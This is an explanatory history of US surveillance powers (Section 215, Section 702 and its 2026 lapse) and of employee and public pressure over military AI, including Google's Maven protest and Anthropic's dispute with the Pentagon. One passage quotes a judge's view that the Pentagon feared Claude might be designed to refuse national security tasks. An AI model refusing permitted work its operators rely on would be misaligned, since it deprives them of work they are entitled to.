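In January 2002, four months after the attacks of 11 September, the Pentagon's research agency opened an office to build Total Information Awareness, a system that would search travel, financial, medical and communications records for signs of terrorist plots. John Poindexter, once Reagan's national security adviser, ran it. The agency described the project openly, but few people noticed until newspapers attacked it in November 2002. Congress restricted the project the following February and cut off its funding in September 2003. The law that ended the funding let some of the tools continue for use against foreign terrorists, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the main components had moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA),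 which intercepts communications, and continued under new names.

Most members of Congress did not know in 2003 that the NSA was already collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The public could not detect the collection, as it had the Army's drilling crews in the suburbs or the fallout that laboratories measured in milk, so opposition had to wait for a leak. On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' call records every day. The source was Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old who worked for an NSA contractor. He argued that the law did not protect contractors who reported wrongdoing, a gap that advocates of whistleblower protection for AI company staff also want to close.

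Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Section 702, a second surveillance power that Snowden exposed, continued to grow. It lapsed in June 2026, but collection under it has continued.

### What the two powers allowed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the government obtain business records and other "tangible things" that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government had to apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. In 2006 the court accepted that nearly all American call records were relevant, because records of unknown terrorists' calls would be among them. Phone companies sent the NSA the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said, and the agency kept the records for five years.

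Analysts could start a search only from a phone number they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism, and in 2012 they used fewer than 300 such numbers. But they could then follow the calls outward for three steps. If every phone has 75 contacts and none overlap, one search reaches 75 + 75² + 75³ numbers, or about 428,000.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) dates from 2008 and covers the contents of messages. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The surveillance court reviews these rules and can approve them for up to a year. The government can then order phone and internet companies to help it collect the messages of any foreigner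 it reasonably believes to be abroad, without a separate court order for each person.

Americans who write to a target have their messages collected too. The FBI can later search the database for an American's messages without a warrant, for example by using an email address. Most of the debate in Congress has been about these searches.

The bulk collection of phone records began in October 2001 on the president's authority alone and stayed officially secret for eleven years and eight months. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was gathering the call records of tens of millions of Americans, but officials would not confirm it, two of the companies denied taking part, and the collection continued. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who had led the fight against Total Information Awareness, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government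 had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. At a public hearing in March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said no. Three months later, Snowden leaked proof of the program that officials could not deny.

### What Americans thought of it

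The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, began asking about the programmes within days:

| Pew survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6–9 June 2013 | The NSA tracking millions of Americans' phone records through secret court orders, to investigate terrorism | 56% acceptable, 41% unacceptable |
| 12–16 June 2013 | The government collecting phone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts | 48% approve, 47% disapprove |
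| July 2013 | The same | 50% approve, 44% disapprove |
| January 2014 | The same | 40% approve, 53% disapprove |

The drop between the first two surveys may be due more to wording than to events, since only the first question mentioned court orders. The later three surveys are comparable, and approval fell eight points between June and January as newspapers published more of Snowden's documents. Even then, the 53% disapproval rate was at a level where, according to Graham's scale, a popular president can still defy the public.

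Public attention was also low. In the first survey, 27% said they were following the story very closely. When President Obama announced changes to the phone records programme in January 2014, half the public had heard nothing about them and only 8% had heard a lot.

Opinion also depended on which party held the presidency. In January 2006, under President George W. Bush, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats found the NSA's warrantless monitoring of terrorism suspects acceptable. In June 2013, under Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats accepted the tracking of phone records. The questions differed, but that can hardly explain why Republicans became less accepting and Democrats more so. Many people apparently based their answers on whether they trusted the president with the power.

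Attitudes could also change quickly after an attack. In July 2013, 47% told Pew that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, and 35% that they had not gone far enough to protect the country. In December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, the figures were 28% and 56%. Congress had changed the law that June, and might well have decided differently six months later.

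### From a narrow defeat to a deadline

On 24 July 2013, seven weeks after the leak, the House held the first vote in Congress on the surveillance it had revealed. Two Michigan congressmen, Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, had proposed an amendment to a defence spending bill that would have stopped the bulk collection of phone records. The White House, the NSA's director and the leaders of both parties in the House opposed it. The House rejected it by 217 to 205, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour. It would have passed the House if seven members had changed sides, though the Senate or the president would probably have stopped it.

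Obama defended the programme in June, but in August he said that the public needed to have confidence in it, not just him. He asked a panel of outside advisers to review it, and in December they recommended that the government stop storing the records. In January 2014 he accepted that the programme should end in its existing form, and limited searches to two steps. By the tests used for the earlier cases, when a president gives up a power he has publicly defended, that is good evidence of outside pressure. Some of that pressure was foreign, since German officials had accused the NSA in October 2013 of monitoring Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone.

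The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism policies, published its report on 23 January 2014. Officials had credited the NSA's programmes with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events. The board examined classified files and found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The nearest thing to a success was the discovery of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the phone-records programme and that the government should end it, while the other two thought it lawful.

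The board's finding gave reformers an argument that did not depend on how people weighed privacy against safety. It also suggests that the government lost little by ending the programme. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that some NSA officials had proposed abandoning it before Snowden's leak because they thought it was not worth the expense.

Congress still took another 16 months. The House passed a first version of the USA FREEDOM Act in May 2014, but it stalled in the Senate that November, where it got 58 of the 60 votes needed to proceed. The bill came back because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015 under a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

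On 7 May a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, because the word "relevant" in the law could not cover everyone's records. The judges did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and they left it running because Congress was about to vote. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, could bring the case only because it was a Verizon customer and the order Snowden leaked showed that the NSA had its records. In February 2013, before the leaks, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the challengers could not prove that anyone had monitored them.

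The ruling made renewing Section 215 unchanged much less useful to the government, since the statute's wording no longer clearly covered the programme. Six days later the House passed a new version of the USA FREEDOM Act by 338 to 88. The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew the old law instead. On 23 May the Senate failed to advance either the House bill, which got 57 votes, or a two-month extension of the old law, which got 45. On 31 May, hours before the deadline, 77 senators voted to take up the House bill. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, used the Senate's rules to delay it until Section 215 had lapsed. The Senate passed the bill on 2 June by 67 to 32, and Obama signed it that evening.

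The response took three days less than two years. Between 23 and 31 May, support for taking up the bill rose by 20 votes. The deadline seems to be the only cause, since public opinion had not changed in that week.

### What the USA FREEDOM Act ended

The Act prohibited bulk collection under Section 215 and related powers. The government now had to name the specific person, account or device whose records it wanted. The NSA shut down the old programme at the end of November 2015, after a six-month transition. The Act also required officials to publish important surveillance court opinions where possible and allowed the court to hear outside lawyers who could argue against the government.

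Under the replacement, phone companies kept the records. With a court order, the NSA could request the call records of a suspect's number and of every number it had contacted. This was much narrower in law, but the NSA still received about 151 million records in 2016 from orders covering 42 targets, and 534 million in 2017 from orders covering 40. These totals count the same call more than once.

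In 2018 the NSA began deleting every record it had collected under the Act, because companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. It suspended the programme early in 2019. The oversight board later found that the programme had cost about $100 million in four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those two led to an investigation.

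Section 215's expanded power came up for renewal again in 2020 and lapsed that March, except for investigations already under way. Both chambers passed bills that year to renew parts of the section, but the House gave up after President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress has never restored the power.

Bulk collection of phone records under this law therefore ended for good, a more complete result than the test-ban treaty achieved. But officials had other sources of data. The NSA had closed a separate programme for Americans' email records in 2011, and the *New York Times* reported in 2015 that the agency could get similar information from collection abroad and under Section 702. Agencies also buy data from commercial brokers, which requires no court order. In January 2024 Wyden published a letter in which the NSA's director confirmed that the agency bought some Americans' internet records.

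### Why Section 702 kept its majority

Congress treated Section 702 very differently and kept renewing it. In December 2012, before the leak, it renewed the power with a House vote of 301 to 118. After the leak, it renewed the power for six years in January 2018, by 256 to 164 in the House and 65 to 34 in the Senate, and for two years in April 2024, by 273 to 147 in the House and 60 to 34 in the Senate. Snowden's disclosures seem to have reduced support somewhat, but not nearly enough to prevent renewal.

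Usefulness explains part of the difference. In July 2014 the same oversight board that had condemned the phone records programme found that Section 702 had helped to uncover plots and that its core was lawful. Officials could also show that they relied on it, and the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Section 702 also formally targets foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections.

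Reformers therefore concentrated on the searches for Americans. In June 2014 the House voted 293 to 123 to defund most warrantless searches, but negotiators dropped the provision from the final spending law. The House approved it again in 2015. In June 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, the House rejected it by 222 to 198.

Their best chance came in the 2024 renewal. By then the surveillance court had disclosed that the FBI had improperly searched for information about racial justice protesters, suspects in the attack on the Capitol and donors to a congressional campaign. On 12 April the House voted on an amendment that would have required a warrant for most such searches. It failed on a 212–212 tie, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favour. President Biden's administration had lobbied against it. Republican leaders had already cut the renewal from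 five years to two to win over members of their own party. This concession mattered more than it seemed to at the time, because it set the next deadline for April 2026.

CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that the 2024 law made 56 changes to the programme. They include a requirement that the FBI's deputy director approve searches for elected officials, candidates and journalists. By the government's count, the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had introduced many of the changes itself before Congress wrote them into law. A renewal vote was approaching at the time, so the deadline may have restrained the FBI before anyone voted.

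The size of the fall is disputed. The Justice Department's inspector general found that an FBI filtering tool had let agents look up people in contact with a target without logging the lookups as searches. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that most of the lookups would probably have met the rules, but that nobody has the data. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group that wants a warrant requirement, said the lookups plainly were searches and the FBI had chosen not to count them.

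The number of foreigners whose messages the agencies collect has grown throughout this period. The government reported 89,138 targets in 2013. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate for 2025 as 349,823, almost four times as many.

### The lapse of 2026

In 2026 the White House wanted an 18-month renewal with no changes. Privacy-minded Republicans wanted a warrant requirement, and some also wanted to ban the government from issuing a digital currency, which has nothing to do with surveillance. The main votes went as follows:

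| Date | Proposal | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | House: five-year renewal with small reforms | 200–220 | Failed |
| 17 April | House: procedural vote on an unchanged 18-month renewal | 197–228 | Failed |
| 29 April | House: three-year renewal with modest reforms | 235–191 | Passed, but the Senate rejected it |
| 30 April | House: extension to 12 June | 261–111 | Became law |
| 5 June | Senate: procedural vote on a further extension | 47–52 | Failed |
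| 11 June | House: three-week extension | 198–218 | Failed |

After the two defeats of 17 April, the House agreed without a recorded vote to extend the power by ten days, to the end of April. Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the 18-month plan, called the extension the "best we could do", according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority* (2026).

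The three-year bill that the House passed on 29 April would have required FBI agents to get a lawyer's approval before targeted reviews of Americans' information and to submit a written reason for each search. Intentional misuse would have carried up to five years in prison. Forty-two Democrats voted for the bill and 22 Republicans voted against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). Its supporters had attached the currency ban to win Republican votes, but the bill failed in the Senate because of the ban. Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that the Senate instead sent back a short extension within a day.

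Stewart Baker, another former NSA general counsel, told Congress that agents should not need a separate warrant to look at information the government had already collected lawfully. Intelligence officials feared that warrants would slow urgent investigations. Reformers replied that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, still applies when the government was listening to someone else. Federal judges in New York have given this argument some support in a 2019 appeals court opinion and a December 2024 district court ruling, but the surveillance court has rejected it, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes.

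Wyden agreed to the extension in return for a deal with the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to get a classified surveillance court opinion published, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). In that opinion, the court had approved the programme on 17 March for another year and reportedly criticised the FBI's filtering tool. The two leaders wrote to the administration asking it to release the opinion within 15 days, so that senators could read it before the next debate. The administration did not, and in September Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that it had also missed the deadline set by law. The USA FREEDOM Act was meant to give the public more of the court's opinions, but it left the executive branch to release them.

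In May, Congress moved towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. In early June, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents on social media, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long defended Section 702 refused to renew it as long as Pulte was Trump's choice. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that Pulte could in theory search for information about Americans, and called this "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, saying that negotiations could resume only if Trump reversed the appointment.

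The Senate blocked an extension on 5 June. All but one of the Democrats who voted opposed it, as did seven Republicans. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that the Republicans mainly objected to the lack of a warrant requirement. On 11 June the House rejected the three-week extension, with 19 Republicans voting against it and seven Democrats voting for it. Republican leaders had used an expedited procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and the bill received less than half the votes. Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June. Newsday described this as the first meaningful lapse since Congress created the power, since the Senate had missed its 2024 deadline only briefly.

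### Collection without a law

Surveillance continued after the lapse because the 2008 law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. The court's approval runs until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Supporters of the program had warned for years that a lapse would blind the intelligence agencies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the week it happened that "we cannot allow that to go dark", according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026).

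Some legislators doubted that companies would keep cooperating. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told The Washington Times (2026) that companies had warned Congress in 2024 that a court's approval would not be enough without the statute's protection against lawsuits. The text of the law mostly contradicts his doubt. According to the Congressional Research Service, the protection continues for orders already issued, the surveillance court can still enforce those orders, and in 2008 the court upheld similar language in an earlier surveillance law. A company that refuses to comply faces fines of $250,000 a day.

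Congress lost interest because collection continued. A few hours after the House vote, Trump had named a more widely accepted candidate, the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton, as permanent director. Senate Democrats then saw a "glide path" to renewal until Trump paused the nomination (Sledge, *Senate Democrats Aren’t Happy About Trump’s Spy Law Ultimatum*, 2026). Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that legislators were in no hurry by mid-July. The Senate confirmed Clayton by 51 to 47 on 28 July (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026), but no renewal followed.

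The November elections then gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which alarmed the Democrats who most wanted a renewal. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, urged Congress to act before the new members arrived, because "it's going to be a very different 702" if it waited. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress did the same in December 2023, when it used the defence bill to extend the power for four months.

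Opponents understood that a separate vote would favour them. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups asking leaders to leave surveillance out of the defence bill. The attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA wrote that delay would put lives at risk. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reported on 20 November that Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform.

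Congress had still not renewed the power by 7 December 2026, when Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026) reported that dozens of House members from both parties had asked their leaders for a separate vote.

If Congress does nothing by 17 March, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target whose communications it wants from American companies, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court could hardly process 350,000 such applications, and many targets would not qualify. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Trump did not commit himself. Such an order would be a clear case of displacement, because the president would be continuing,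 on his own authority, surveillance that Congress had allowed to end.

### What a sunset clause can do

A sunset clause shifts the burden of assembling a majority from a programme's opponents to its supporters. In July 2013, opponents of the phone records programme needed a majority to stop it and fell a few votes short. When the programme came up for renewal in 2015, its supporters needed a majority to continue it, as well as 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Because a programme with a sunset clause ends if Congress does not act, 41 senators can stop it by blocking renewal. Without a deadline, even a majority can achieve less than that, as in 2014, when the House voted against warrantless searches by a margin of 170 votes but the vote had no effect.

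The clause does not determine who uses this power or for what. In 2026 it was used by people who wanted a warrant requirement, people who wanted to ban a digital currency, and Democrats who objected to Pulte. The clause also does not guarantee a real choice, because leaders can attach a renewal to a bill that members dare not reject. The transition rule weakens it further, because nothing is cut off until nine months after the deadline. That is a much milder threat than senators faced in 2015, which may be why so few senators hurried in 2026.

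A sunset clause also has to be in the law from the start. Congress put one on Section 215 in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks, when almost no politician wanted to oppose the Patriot Act. Members who would not vote against new powers were willing to make them temporary. That decision did more to end the phone records programme than most of what happened in 2013, although Congress had only ever renewed the section until the leak gave it a reason to do otherwise.

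Courts and companies strengthened the case for reform in 2015. The appeals court's ruling meant that Congress could no longer easily renew the old text. Large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, had campaigned for reform since December 2013, because foreign customers might stop trusting them with their data. One industry-backed research group estimated that American cloud computing firms could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The Act also suited phone companies, since it did not force them to keep records longer than they wanted. Business interests were less helpful to reformers in 2026, because companies mainly want Section 702 to protect them from lawsuits, which a renewal does.

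The alliance between civil libertarians in both parties lasted throughout the period. It won 205 votes in 2013 and 212 in 2024, and it survived four changes of party in the White House and the House of Representatives. But it was too small to cause the 2026 lapse by itself. Republican opposition stayed about the same, with 20 rebels on the 18-month plan in April, 22 on the three-year bill and 19 on 11 June, but Democratic support fell. Forty-two Democrats supported a three-year renewal on 29 April, and only seven supported a three-week extension six weeks later. The share of House members voting for a short extension fell from 70% to 48%.

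The privacy group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) instead blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reform. That refusal explains why Congress had no long-term law by June and depended on short extensions, which left the power at risk of lapsing when the Pulte dispute began, but not why the House easily approved one of these extensions in April and rejected the next. Without Pulte, Congress would very probably have extended the power again, and perhaps renewed it for three years without a warrant requirement.

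### How much of this was public opinion

Public opinion had some influence in 2013 and 2014, even though few people ranked surveillance among their main concerns. Obama gave up the phone records programme, which he had defended, citing public confidence as a reason. Clapper said in 2014 that the government should have told Americans about the programme after the 2001 attacks, and that they would probably have accepted it. If he was right, secrecy damaged the programme more than an open debate would have. But he said this after the programme was in trouble, and the public might have accepted almost anything in 2001.

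Even so, the polls were close, and a contractor, three judges and the members of Congress who refused to renew Section 215 did the most to end bulk collection. Public opinion made their task easier because neither party could expect to lose many votes by restricting the programme. If 80% of the public had wanted to keep it, the reform would probably have failed. On this reading, the public permitted the reform more than it demanded it. The programme's low value mattered at least as much as public opinion, which had much less effect on Section 702, a power the agencies would not give up.

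There is less evidence that the public influenced events in 2026. The Democrats who changed their votes in June were reacting to Pulte's appointment (Sledge, 2026, *Hakeem Jeffries Finally Finds a Spine*). Their leaders had not rallied them against the surveillance power in April, when Trump already had it. Their distrust may have matched that of Democratic voters, who in 2006 and 2013 had also judged surveillance partly by who was president. But the lawmakers acted within days of the appointment, without a mass campaign.

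Campaigners nevertheless presented the November elections as a verdict on surveillance. Demand Progress cited the outcry over Flock cameras, which read the licence plates of passing cars, as proof that Americans do not want mass surveillance. Flock cameras stand on particular streets, so residents can complain about them to their city council, much as they did about missile sites. Section 702 has no local site for them to oppose. Voters changed its prospects by electing a different Congress, probably for reasons that had little to do with it.

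## Public and employee pressure on military and frontier AI, 2018–2026

In 2018, Google employees openly protested the company's contract work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and won within three months. Eight years later, the Pentagon was using Maven to help choose targets in a war with Iran, and another AI company, Anthropic, was suing the Pentagon over penalties for refusing to allow two uses of its models.

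That lawsuit was still open in late 2026, and Washington had not yet settled how to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Any conclusions about this case therefore apply only as of early December 2026.

### Google leaves Project Maven

Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017, as part of its cloud division's push to win government business, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Pentagon had announced the programme itself, but Google worked through a Virginia contractor called ECS Federal, which The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal Google's role. That role became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter that said "Google should not be in the business of war" (Common Dreams, 2018), and several resigned.

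On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. An email to the signers, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), added that the company would "not pursue similar DoD contracts".

Google's decision to give up the contract soon after the protest began is strong evidence that its employees had influence. Managers had resisted at first and had played the contract down as a $9 million deal, while expecting it to grow to $250 million a year. No other cause for their reversal is apparent. Unlike the Chicago scientists of 1945, Google's engineers could talk to reporters and find work at a rival, and the company needed them more than it needed one contract.

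But the protesters had influence only over Google. The data company Palantir built what became the Maven Smart System, and the Pentagon did not intend to stop. The Intercept (2019) reported that a Pentagon advisory board had compared the race to adopt AI with the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

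Google's own withdrawal did not last either. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, the company later removed the language on weapons from its AI principles, won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and made its Gemini models available to three million defence personnel. When it began negotiating over classified work in 2026, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter of protest, but Google signed a new contract anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, concluded that the staff's leverage now appeared limited.

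The second letter had about a seventh as many signers as the first, which may be enough to explain why it failed. Google's position had also changed. In 2018 it could leave quietly, but by 2026 its main rivals were selling to the military and the Pentagon had just punished a supplier for refusing its terms.

The employees also pointed out that Google cannot monitor how the military uses its models on classified networks cut off from the internet, a problem their predecessors had not faced. Staff can learn about a contract they object to from the news, but they will probably never know if the military later misuses the model.

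### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

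That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon objected to any company setting such limits. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that the two categories contained a large grey area and the military could not negotiate over individual cases. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In practice Anthropic had no veto either. It could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut the model down, so the restrictions were only contractual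 promises.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

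Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed within days, and Toropin (2026) called it unprecedented. Congress had created the power in case an adversary sabotaged a national security system, and officials had previously used the label only for foreign adversaries.

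Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. In a Pentagon memorandum justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In the earlier cases, officials often softened a policy because they feared publicity, but if Lin is right, publicity made these officials harsher.

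### Two courts and a replacement

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She added that the department could still choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge under the other law, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse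 national security tasks, as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent 2026, DefenseScoop). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

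The Pentagon replaced Claude in the meantime, but not immediately. The Iran war began the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude inside Maven to help select and rank targets, according to *Washington Post* sources cited by McNamee. In mid-March the department's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing Claude in those operations (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

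Michael said that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers, and had moved Maven months earlier. He told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to play down the disruption, but neither court had stopped the department from changing suppliers.

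Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its models out of future military work, but the work continued with other suppliers, as it had after Google left Maven. The refusal may also have weakened the position of the next company that objects, because a department with several suppliers has less to fear from losing one. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute, and that the department's first aim was now to have several.

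The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model it offered first to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. A company ahead of its rivals can apparently refuse the Pentagon and keep other parts of the government as customers.

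### OpenAI changes its contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Users posted about quitting ChatGPT, and tens of thousands of people upvoted such posts on Reddit. On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company should not have rushed the deal, and published new contract language that prohibited the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The published terms on autonomous weapons relied on existing law and Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

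About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters the next day. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that they were worried about surveillance, killer robots, jobs, electricity, billionaires and human extinction, and that many of them used AI every day. It also reports that OpenAI had resumed negotiations to seek further safeguards because its first attempt had not reassured the public.

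The street protest came too late to have caused the first changes, so customers and employees are the more likely cause. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" and said OpenAI had accepted the deal because it "cared about placating employees". He was an angry competitor and later apologised for the memo's tone. But he assumed that OpenAI had to placate its employees, and in March some of them joined Google employees in filing a brief in support of Anthropic in the appeals court.

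The pressure on OpenAI probably improved one clause on surveillance but had no visible effect on how much AI the military could obtain. Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its general AI portal on 31 August, where Gemini was already available.

### What Americans tell the pollsters

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It also cites the Quinnipiac poll in the table below. The other figures come from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

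| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Whether Americans favour or oppose an AI data centre in their local area | About 70% opposed, 48% strongly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned Americans are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, asked of US adults | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
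| Gallup, October 2026 | Which issues matter most to voters in the midterm elections | The economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first |

Majorities of both parties gave the "too fast" answer, according to AP-NORC's report. On Graham's scale, 64% would be enough to influence policy, but the scale measures support for a particular policy, and "too fast" isn't one. Someone who gives that answer may want a treaty, a tax on data centres or only fewer chatbots in schools. The 73% figure has the same limitation, since people can be somewhat concerned about extinction without wanting any particular government action.

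So far, few Americans name AI in answer to Gallup's "most important problem" question. Even the 4% that AI Futures Project predicted for 2027 would be a marked rise from the figures earlier in 2026. The October survey of midterm issues used a different question, so it cannot test that prediction.

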